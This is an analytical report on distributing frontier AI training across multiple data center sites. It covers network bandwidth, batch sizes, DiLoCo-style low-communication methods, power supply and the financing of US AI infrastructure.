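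For the 2,000 trillion tokens in the 10 GW design, the formula gives a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest dataset in the experiments had only about 549 billion tokens, less than 1/3,000 of that amount. Two recent models provide a rough check at intermediate sizes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 17 trillion tokens with batches of up to 134 million, where the formula predicts a critical size of 125 million. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a run on 33 trillion tokens with batches of up to 94 million, where the formula predicts 170 million. Developers don't necessarily train at the critical size, but the formula still gives sensible numbers for datasets 30 to 60 times as large as the largest in the experiments.

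Newer training methods may allow larger batches. Both of those models used an optimizer called Muon, while Bergsma's team used the older AdamW. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that Muon kept its quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the formula fails under a now-common schedule for update sizes, because larger batches needed less data than smaller ones late in training. But their test models had at most a billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much this would help a very large run.

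### The 10 GW design

Ten gigawatts of facility power would run about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 3.7 million chips. At 30 percent of their peak speed, these chips could train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days, using about 100 times as much computation as xAI's Grok 4. The model would use only 4 trillion of its parameters for any one token. Sevilla and Troynikov chose a run that learns only from existing text because such a run is hard to divide among sites. Developers now spend much of their computation having models generate data and attempt tasks, which is easier to divide.

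The time for each step and each exchange follows from a few numbers:

1. 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion make about 1.8 million steps.
2. 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, which leaves about 4.8 seconds of computation per step.
3. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer in optical fiber, so a 4,800 km ring adds 24 milliseconds. Switches at the 23 sites add less than one more.
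4. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 144 terabytes, or 1.15 petabits.
5. A link that carries 6 petabits per second needs 0.19 seconds to send them.
6. Each exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, or 4.5 percent of the computing time.

Even if every chip sat idle during every exchange, the run would take about 104.5 days instead of 100.

The distance between sites matters little compared with the capacity of the links. In its 2024 study of AI scaling, Epoch AI assumed an 11,000 km loop and two trips around it for each exchange, a delay of 110 milliseconds. Even with that delay, the exchange in the 10 GW design would take only 0.30 seconds, most of it spent sending the data through the links.

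The design needs six petabits per second on every stretch of the ring, 30 times what the MAREA cable under the Atlantic can carry. In October 2026 the company WhiteFiber began selling access to two data centers 83 km apart, linked at 136 terabits per second according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). The design needs 44 times that capacity. Still, WhiteFiber's link could carry a full set of gradients for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in about 0.19 seconds. Commercial links are therefore already fast enough for some large current models, at least between two nearby sites.

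The exchange time also depends on how many of the model's parameters are idle at any moment. Computing time depends on the 4 trillion parameters used for each token, but the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. The model has 18 total parameters for each active one, compared with 33 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's ratio, the exchange would take 0.37 seconds, or about 8 percent of the computing time.

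### What happens with smaller batches

The 4.5 percent figure relies on very large batches. If the batches were ten times smaller, the sites would compute for only 0.48 seconds between exchanges, but each exchange would still take 0.22 seconds. That is nearly half as long as the computation, so a 100-day run could stretch to 145 days.

A developer might choose a smaller batch because the critical size doesn't make the best use of a fixed amount of data. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula for the optimal size, which gives about 305 million tokens for the 10 GW run. Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives only 45 million. The table compares these sizes with the design's batch size.

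| Batch size | Basis | Computing time per step | Exchange as a share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | critical size, Bergsma and colleagues | 4.8 s | 4.5% |
| 630 million | *DeepSeek-V4*'s largest batch, scaled up for more data | 2.7 s | 8% |
| 305 million | optimal size, Schaipp | 1.3 s | 16% |
| 110 million | a tenth of the design's | 0.48 s | 45% |
| 45 million | optimal size, Bergsma and colleagues | 0.20 s | 110% |

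The computation takes 100 days, so each percentage is also the number of days the exchanges would add if the chips sat idle during them.

The chips don't have to wait for the whole exchange. The backward pass finishes the last layer's gradients first, so the sites can start exchanging them while the chips work on earlier layers. Khona and colleagues use a similar method inside a cluster, sending the updated parameters in groups while the next forward pass begins. With complete overlap, the batch of 110 million tokens would cause no delay, because 0.22 seconds of exchange fits within 0.48 seconds of computing. The batch of 45 million tokens would add about 10 days instead of 110 days.

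In practice, the overlap would be less complete because a site often has to process its share of the batch in several portions and add up their gradients, which aren't final until the last portion is processed. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 0.32 seconds for a batch of 110 million. If each site used four equal portions, only the last 0.08 seconds would be available for overlap, and the exchanges would add about 29 days, compared with 45 without overlap.

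The design's 5 percent limit also leaves out the data that large batches waste. By the formula in *Power Lines*, a run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum data. With the exchanges added, it takes about 2.1 times as long as an ideal run that wastes no data and never stops to communicate. At a tenth of the critical size, the run takes 1.6 times as long as the ideal, even if the chips wait for every exchange. The run is shortest at about a fifth of the critical size, where it takes 1.5 times as long. So a developer may be better off with a smaller batch and slower exchanges than the design assumes. Only part of the extra time comes from distance, because a single campus with 3.7 million chips would also need large batches to keep them all busy.

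### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and the 120 pairs of fiber inside it add only $6,700 per kilometer. Over 4,800 km, that comes to about $290 million. Each site also needs about 240 switches at roughly $20,000 apiece, which adds $120 million across all 23 sites.

The data center buildings would cost about $90 billion, so the network adds less than half a percent to that. The $90 billion assumes about $12 million per megawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI counts as 7.7 GW of the 10 GW the sites would draw in total. The racks of chips would cost another $150 billion.

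The $410 million excludes the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. If each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, the network would need 7,500 at each end of every link, or 345,000 in all. At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion. The estimate also excludes amplifiers, which Epoch AI expects to add no more than $4.8 million. If that figure covers only one pair of fibers, equipping all 120 pairs would cost up to $580 million. With these additions, the network would cost about $4.4 billion, which is less than 2 percent of the cost of the buildings and racks, so cost is a weak objection to splitting a run.

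Judging by WhiteFiber's link, the design may also need more fiber. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the link uses 12 strands, or six pairs. Each pair therefore carries at most 23 terabits per second, compared with 51 in the design. At WhiteFiber's rate, the ring would need about 265 pairs instead of 120. The extra fiber would cost only about $40 million, but it would also need more amplifiers.

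### Whether the power would be available

Sevilla and Troynikov looked for gas plants that run far below their capacity and imagined a data center near each one. Rock Springs in Maryland has the most spare capacity, almost 800 MW, because it runs only when demand peaks and produces 2 percent of what it could over a year. The 23 plants have 10.03 GW of spare capacity in total, and without even the smallest, at 307 MW, the run would not have enough power. Epoch AI thinks these particular plants are unlikely to be available and uses them as a sign of how much power a company could find nearby.

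They are an imperfect sign because Epoch AI counts the capacity each plant leaves unused on average. A plant that runs at full power for half the year would count as half spare, even though it has nothing to spare while running. Plants like Rock Springs, by contrast, rarely run. To supply a data center all year, Rock Springs would have to run about 50 times as much as it does now, which would take far more gas and maintenance, and perhaps a new air permit if its current one limits its hours.

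Judging by their coordinates, 16 of the 23 plants, with 7.1 GW of the spare capacity, are in PJM's territory. PJM relies on plants like these on the coldest mornings, so the data centers would probably have to cut their power use then, like data centers that use the spare capacity in the Duke estimate.

Splitting a run moves demand for electricity without reducing it. Ten gigawatts for 100 days is 24 TWh, whether it goes to one site or 23. But splitting lets a developer use pockets of spare power that are each too small for a giant campus. If the whole region is short of power plants, spreading the same demand around it doesn't help. Moving some of the sites to the Southwest would help more, and the longer ring would add little delay.

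The sites might not connect to the grid sooner either. Each would draw more than 300 MW, and Epoch AI reports that connection requests above 200 MW take over 55 months. The requests could at least proceed at the same time, and the run could start once enough had succeeded. Data centers next to power plants might also share the plants' existing connections, under the terms FERC set for PJM in June 2026. However, the developer would need permission from many communities instead of one.

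A distributed run could adapt well to local power cuts. Suppose an average site, with about 4 percent of the chips, has to halve its power. If it keeps its usual share of the batch, it takes twice as long and the other 22 sites have to wait, so the whole run slows to half speed. If the software instead gives it half as much text, the run slows by only about 2 percent. This would help less in a regional cold spell, when the sites in PJM might all have to cut back at once.

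### Faults and fiber

With 23 sites and the links between them, something will fail more often than on a single campus. If each site works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, all 23 will be working only 79 percent of the time. A run that stops whenever a site is missing would lose about a fifth of its time. A run that can continue without the missing sites would lose about 1 percent of its computing power on average, and a local blackout wouldn't stop it. A distributed run therefore needs software that can drop a site and bring it back, and Epoch AI counts this kind of engineering among the main disadvantages of distributed training.

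Network failures need a quick response too. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross*, warn that ordinary internet routing can take several seconds to recover from a broken link, about as long as a training step in the 10 GW design. They propose a method that detects failures in milliseconds. If the sites are connected in a ring, one broken link would leave them connected in a line, and they could still combine their gradients at almost the same speed. A second break would split the network in two.

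Building the ring could also take a long time. The cable would cross many states, and Epoch AI expects the permits to be complicated. The 120 pairs would require about 1.15 million km of fiber. om.co's *Say Hello to the Internet of AI* (2026) reports a growing fiber shortage and says Meta has signed a multi-year supply agreement with the manufacturer Corning. Developers could avoid some of the digging by leasing fiber already in the ground, as WhiteFiber did, but every stretch of the ring would need 20 times as many strands as WhiteFiber leased.

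### Whether developers would choose to split a run

Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build sites of several gigawatts first and to split training runs only when they can't get enough power in one place. A single campus is simpler to run and would still be suitable if a future training method needed more communication than long links can carry. For runs above 10 GW, they expect companies to connect sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

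At that scale, a single campus is hard to supply from the grid. The largest American power lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, and utilities are reluctant to build for one huge customer, because if it went bankrupt, its power would be harder to resell than a 400 MW customer's. The authors also pointed out in October 2025 that they knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, but developers have since planned several on-site plants above 2.5 GW. Large campuses are therefore easier to supply than the authors thought, which makes splitting a run less urgent.

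So far, developers are building giant sites and linking sites at the same time. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) credits the first phase of Meta's gigawatt-scale cluster with making the company's latest models possible, which fits the prediction. But Microsoft didn't wait for a multi-gigawatt site before connecting smaller ones. It has already linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train models together, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The campuses are about 700 miles apart (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory?*), and Epoch AI puts the Atlanta site at only 636 MW of IT power. Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks to link data centers across regions, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026).

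## What low-communication methods and real multi-site runs have shown

In the 23-site design, the sites exchange gradients at every training step, which takes an enormous amount of fiber. Low-communication methods let each site train alone for dozens or hundreds of steps between exchanges, so the sites can use much smaller links. The resulting models are often slightly worse for the same amount of computation, and developers have tested these methods only on models far smaller than frontier models. Google trained Gemini 2.5, a frontier model, across several buildings, but it used ordinary data parallelism.

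### How DiLoCo works

Most of these methods descend from DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo*. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, such as 100 or 500, without contacting the others.
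3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. An "outer" optimizer applies the average to the starting model, and every site begins the next round from the result.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and site A lowers it to 0.90 while site B lowers it to 0.94. The average drop is 0.08, so simple averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so if the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it will end up below 0.92. Douillard's team found that this optimizer worked much better than simple averaging.

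DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. The sites' copies of the model diverge during a round, so each site is soon computing gradients for a slightly different model, which can reduce the quality of the final model.

### How much bandwidth it saves

In the 10 GW design, the sites exchange 1.15 petabits every 4.8 seconds, an average of 240 terabits per second on each link. If they exchanged changes every 100 steps instead, the same amount of data would cross each link every 480 seconds, and the average would fall to 2.4 terabits per second. WhiteFiber's existing 136-terabit link could carry each exchange in about 8.5 seconds, so the chips would wait less than 2 percent of the time.

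The original method sends everything at once, so the link is busy for a few seconds and then idle for minutes. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues. With 100 pieces, the sites in the 10 GW design could send one per step, and a steady 2.4 terabits per second would be enough. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 would cut that to 0.6 terabits per second. A single 800-gigabit transceiver at each end of a link could carry this, compared with the 7,500 that the synchronous design needs.

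Rounding to too few bits makes training worse. In Google's tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, while 2 bits raised it by 32 percent (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000 km fiber link and found that a tiny test model needed about 5 bits. A small language model needed only 1 bit early in training, but Google's result suggests that 1 bit wouldn't be enough for long.

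Reddy also found that rounding errors can build up over many rounds unless the central copy of the model receives exactly the same rounded update as the sites. A few bits set the scale for a whole block of numbers, and an error rate of one in a million in those bits was enough to ruin a run.

### How much quality it costs

In the original experiments, a model with 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02 when eight groups of chips exchanged changes every 500 steps, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism using the same time and computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. However, the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters. The team also tuned the outer optimizer but not the ordinary training settings, which may have put data parallelism at a disadvantage.

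*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compares DiLoCo and data parallelism more fairly by tuning both at each model size. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was, with an exchange every 30 steps.

| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
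| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The gap grows with the number of sites but shrinks as models get larger. With two sites, DiLoCo was slightly better at 2.4 billion parameters, and runs at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters supported that result.

Closing a 1.1 percent gap in loss would take about 26 percent more computation, at the rate of improvement seen in the same experiments. There, going from 1.3 billion to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times as much computation and lowered the loss by only 5.4 percent. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a larger penalty, with going from one site to eight equivalent to dividing the training computation by 1.5.

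If each eightfold increase in the number of sites had the same effect, a 23-site run would need roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much computation as a run at one site. In the synchronous design, communication adds less than 5 percent to training time. A developer who can get the fiber would therefore do better to exchange gradients at every step, unless this extra computation disappears in very large models.

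There are some signs that low-communication training might match data parallelism. In Google's 2026 experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model trained in eight separate groups averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, compared with 56.2. With longer training, a 2-billion-parameter model went from slightly behind on text after 26 billion tokens to slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion. But with 16 groups instead of eight, a briefly trained model of that size fell from 37.6 to 33.6 on the vision benchmarks. These models are also far smaller than frontier models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has almost 180 times as many parameters as the 9-billion-parameter model.

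Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine the sites' work. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the drawbacks of DiLoCo's reduced communication to this step. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' copies of the model differ slightly after each exchange, which reduces waiting and gives results close to DiLoCo's.

### When chips fail

Standard DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest one at the end of a round. Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, avoids this by letting each group of chips train at its own pace. A central program collects pieces of the model from the groups that are ready, waits briefly for the others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. If a group fails, the rest keep training. When it returns, it copies a recent version of the model from a healthy group.

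The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled groups of chips spent 88 percent of their computing time on useful work. Data parallelism reached 58 percent when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27 percent when it couldn't. The public announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), compares the 88 percent only with the 27 percent, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for a well-run cluster.

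Real chips may also fail less often than Google's simulation assumes. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, the 3.7 million chips in the 10 GW design would fail about as often as 640,000 chips in the simulation. A data-parallel run would do useful work about 69 percent of the time, compared with at least 96 percent for a run with 23 decoupled groups. The decoupled run would get about 1.4 times as much done, enough to offset the low estimate of the quality penalty but not the high one.

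### Experiments across several sites

Google's largest real test of Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the chips in one data center.

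It was also more than 20 times faster than data parallelism over the same links. The team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning to use data parallelism would have reserved much more bandwidth. The result is still good evidence that distance doesn't have to slow a run, at least for a model of that size.

Another Google experiment imitated a daily cycle in which extra chips became available for part of a run. When the number of chips temporarily quadrupled, Decoupled DiLoCo finished the same work in 38 percent less time, while data parallelism saved 20 percent. With 25 percent more chips, data parallelism became slower, because stopping to add them took more time than they saved. A data center that has spare power only at night could therefore contribute more easily to a Decoupled DiLoCo run than to a data-parallel one.

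*PowerScale* also tries to match training to the available power. It groups neighboring sites with similar amounts of spare power. Sites in a group exchange updates often over fast local links, and each group sends a combined update to the other groups less often. In a simulation of 100 sites, this method used up to 3.9 times less energy than having every site report directly to one center.

Most of that saving comes from an inefficient starting point. The computation takes about the same energy under either arrangement, so at least 74 percent of the original energy use must have gone to communication and waiting. A run with good fiber links would have far less waste to remove.

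Chinese researchers instead divided the model's layers among sites. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 64 Huawei Ascend processors in three data centers, with links of 3.2 terabits per second over 120 km. Their software starts extra forward passes early, so processors have work while they wait for results from another site. This cut the idle share of computing time by up to 79 percent and made each training step about 9 percent faster. Both gains are relative to a standard schedule on the same three sites, so they don't show how much slower the run was than it would have been in one building.

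University researchers have shown that the basic idea also works with mixed equipment. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to about a billion parameters across several campuses and found that training was stable. Many of the difficulties they describe are administrative, such as incompatible software versions and firewalls that block incoming connections. A company that owns all its sites can avoid most of these.

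### What the large companies have done

The public record contains one clear case of a frontier model trained in more than one building, along with some tests and a new network.

| Company | What it trained | Distance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | several nearby buildings | finished frontier model |
| NVIDIA | 340-billion-parameter model | two data centers 1,000 km apart | test, May 2025 |
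| Google DeepMind | 12-billion-parameter model | four US regions | research run, 2026 |
| Microsoft | no finished model named | Wisconsin to Atlanta, about 1,100 km | network in place |

Epoch AI reports that Google split the Gemini 2.5 run across buildings with the same kind of data parallelism as the 10 GW design. The buildings were close together, so the run provides little evidence about training over long distances. *PowerScale* says that Google spreads the training of its largest models over several campuses and metropolitan areas, but doesn't name the models.

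NVIDIA's test is better evidence about distance. It used a similar method with a fairly large model, though at two sites rather than 23. Microsoft has gone furthest in building a permanent network for multi-site training, between its Fairwater campuses, but a working link doesn't show that a frontier model has been fully trained across them.

Developers have shown separately that they can train a frontier model across nearby buildings and a smaller one across distant sites. Training a frontier model across two distant sites looks like a modest step from there, but training a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 sites would be a much larger one.

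### Training over the public internet

Some smaller companies want to train models on thousands of computers owned by different people and connected over the ordinary internet. This would use electricity connections that homes and offices already have, so in principle it could avoid the wait for grid power. But a typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years.

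Low-communication methods make smaller runs possible. The startup Prime Intellect used one to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. The computers trained for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging changes rounded to 8 bits, so they were computing 84 percent of the time. By late 2025, another network, Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model.

The company Pluralis Research opened its *Agora* run to anyone who wanted to contribute a computer. The run trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system divides the model's layers among computers, as GeoPipe does, but compresses the data passing between them about a hundredfold. Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63 percent as efficient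 as a centralized run on H100 chips, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing capacity for the same work.

That is impressive for home internet connections, but the run was small. It took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than half as many as INTELLECT-1 took and about 1/20,000 as many as xAI's Grok 4 took.

Epoch AI found that since 2020, the largest internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, internet runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

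Epoch AI doubts that internet projects can gather enough computers to keep growing that fast. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, one 25th of the number used to train Grok 4. Based on Folding@home and the Bitcoin network, Epoch AI thinks today's training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. They would have to grow about 3 million-fold to catch up with the frontier by the end of 2030, because frontier training runs will keep growing too. Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade therefore looks safe, even if its estimate of the available computers is much too low.

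### Why newer kinds of AI work are easier to spread out

Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of existing text, is the hardest kind of work to divide. In reinforcement learning, which is easier to divide, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts. Chips can do this without exchanging gradients, as long as they have a recent copy of the model and a way to send back text.

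The text takes up very little bandwidth. Epoch AI estimated 20 billion tokens per second for all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. At four bytes per token, that would be 640 gigabits per second, less than 0.5% of the capacity of WhiteFiber's link.

Sending out new copies of the model takes more bandwidth. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about four minutes to reach a site over a 100-gigabit link. But the sites generating attempts can keep working with a copy that is two to five updates old while the new one transfers. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with the help of more than 800 computers. The computers generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model, partly because the software discarded attempts that were not useful for training.

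Generating synthetic data, which means having a model write text for later training, is even easier to spread across sites, because each site can run a finished model and send its text at any time. Inference for customers is also easy to spread because the requests are independent.

As developers put more of their computation into these kinds of work, they need less power in one place. If a 10 GW project splits its computation equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and four-fifths of the reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, as in INTELLECT-2, other sites could do 40 percent of the computation. The main site would then need an average of 6 GW instead of 10, or 4 GW if pretraining fell to a quarter of the computation.

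A developer would get the full benefit only by overlapping two models, pretraining one while the other goes through reinforcement learning. Otherwise the main site would be short of power during pretraining and partly idle afterward. The 4-to-1 ratio comes from one fairly small model, and developers rarely publish how they divide their computation, so the actual saving could be quite different.

Spreading the work out also makes smaller and less reliable power supplies more useful. A site that generates attempts can shut down for a few hours when the grid is short of power, while the rest of the run continues with slightly less training data. Such a site suits non-firm grid service much better than a giant pretraining site, where a cut in power slows the whole run.

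## Whether foreign money adds power capacity in the United States

Splitting AI work across sites lets developers use smaller supplies of power, but someone still has to pay for the power plants. Japan, South Korea and three Gulf states have pledged about $3.4 trillion to the United States, partly for electricity and data centers. So far the pledges have led to plans but no new power. Two planned gas plants, in Ohio and Texas, would provide 15.7 GW, but the first of that capacity isn't due until 2028. The largest technology companies could have paid for both plants themselves, so foreign money helps most when it brings extra equipment or when foreign investors accept risks that others refuse.

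### Whether AI companies are short of money

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centers. That was more than their operating cash flow (the cash a business generates before it invests), which was $542.9 billion. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) finds no earlier shortfall of this kind in records going back to 2011. A year before, the five companies had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending.

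The shortfall arrived about when Epoch AI expected it. Capital spending had been growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by 23 percent, so the two were due to cross around the third quarter of 2026. According to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026), the companies' annual capital spending should rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their operating cash flow by $340 billion. Their annual cash flow after capital spending would therefore fall by $194 billion.

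They have covered the difference fairly easily so far. They cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, and used about $65 billion from reserves, borrowing and share sales to cover the deficit and the remaining payouts to shareholders. Alphabet raised about $41 billion in one quarter. Meta's free cash flow (what remains after capital spending) has turned negative, but it still has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months (Newsroom America, 2026, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*), yet Amazon plans to spend more in 2027.

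Financing is getting more expensive, though. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after it reported its results, and Phillips argues that the AI boom now depends on capital markets' willingness to fund it. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large companies to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on outside investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and by October was seeking about $30 billion more, according to *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026). Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It also had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its cash would cover about 16 percent of that. The rest has to come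 from future revenue or new investors, because the labs mostly rent computing under multiyear contracts.

Borrowing is expensive for AI labs. Funds linked to the investment firm Blackstone plan to lend $9 billion toward 1.5 GW of Google's AI chips for Anthropic, at a yield above 10 percent. The interest would be at least $900 million a year, while 1.5 GW of data center capacity rents for $15 billion to $18 billion a year. The loan would pay for only part of the chips, but a lab that can fill its data centers with paying customers can still afford the interest. Bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic are pressing for investment-grade credit ratings (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*), which would make borrowing cheaper.

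Companies short of money would probably cut spending on chips before power plants, because a power plant costs so little compared with the data center it supplies. Four of the largest companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they would spend the full cost of the Ohio power plant in 17 days.

### Japan's $550 billion

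In 2025 Japan agreed to provide up to $550 billion in investment and loans for American projects, and the United States agreed to cap tariffs on most Japanese imports at 15 percent. According to Power Magazine, the American government chooses the projects. Candidates on a first list in October 2025 ranged from $350 million to $100 billion each (Bloomberg's *Japan, US Name First Projects in Flagship $550 Billion Fund* (2025)).

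By December 2026 the two governments had announced seven projects worth up to $130 billion, but Japan had released only $15.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Japan resists US pressure on nuclear reactors and mineral projects* (2026). That is 12 percent of the projects' announced value and less than 3 percent of the pledge.

More than $100 billion of the $130 billion is for three power projects, which include gas plants by the American company NextEra and nuclear reactors, according to E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects*. The third round of funding, in October 2026, went to chip factories in New York (Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026)).

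The largest gas project is at Portsmouth, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. Japan would provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of gas generation, and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, would build a 10 GW data center campus beside it. Construction is expected to start in late 2026 and the first electricity is expected in 2028, according to Power 107's *Trump: Japan to invest $36B in U.S. energy, mineral projects*. Officials have already held a groundbreaking ceremony for the campus, but Gearino (2026) reports in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts see more risks than potential benefits in the plan.

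The Portsmouth project would add a lot of power for AI but possibly none for other customers. Its gas plant would join PJM's grid, where gas is rated at 78 percent of capacity. The plant would therefore count for about 7.2 GW at peak hours, 2.8 GW less than the finished campus would draw. The project would make PJM's winter shortage worse unless SoftBank builds fewer data centers than planned, adds more generation or cuts its power use on the coldest mornings.

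The plant is also expensive at $3,600 per kilowatt, about twice what developers were paying for small gas turbines in late 2025, although the Portsmouth price may include more site work.

### South Korea, SoftBank and the Gulf states

South Korea made a similar trade deal worth $350 billion. Its main power project so far is a gas plant at Encinal, Texas, which would cost $22.3 billion and provide 6,472 MW. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the first stage should open in 2029 and the rest by 2032. Udinmwen (2026), in *A giant Texas gas plant could draw billions from South Korea*, calls Encinal the most expensive gas plant ever built. That would be true only if Portsmouth, at $33 billion, never opens or counts as several plants. The Korean plan also includes nuclear plants and cooperation on a gas export project in Alaska.

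SoftBank, a private investor in the $500 billion Stargate program, has bought a former electric vehicle factory in Ohio for the program, but Stargate's Ohio site had no chips running in early 2026. The American developer Crusoe built the campus that is running, in Abilene, Texas, so that campus is little evidence of what SoftBank's money adds.

MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, was another founding partner in Stargate. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the combined commitments of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at roughly $2.5 trillion. But Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) estimates that Gulf investment in AI is tens of billions of dollars a year, which it calls "significant, but not critical."

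Several differences explain the gap:

- **Time.** The pledges cover many years. The UAE's, for example, is $1.4 trillion over ten years. If all $2.5 trillion were spread over a decade, it would come to $250 billion a year.
- **Scope.** The UAE's pledge also covers energy and manufacturing. CSIS describes the total as commitments to "U.S.-linked" technology, and its examples include an Amazon project in Riyadh and Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia, neither of which adds capacity in the United States.
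- **Means.** The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold just over $5 trillion in total. To honor the pledges from existing wealth, they would have to move about half of everything they own. The war with Iran has also cut the oil income that would supply new money.

Epoch's figure is the better guide to how much AI developers will receive, although it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the Gulf states invested $50 billion a year, all of it in American data centers, that would pay for about 1.7 GW a year at $30 billion per gigawatt. The real figure is probably lower, because much of the money buys shares in AI companies and some goes to projects in the Gulf.

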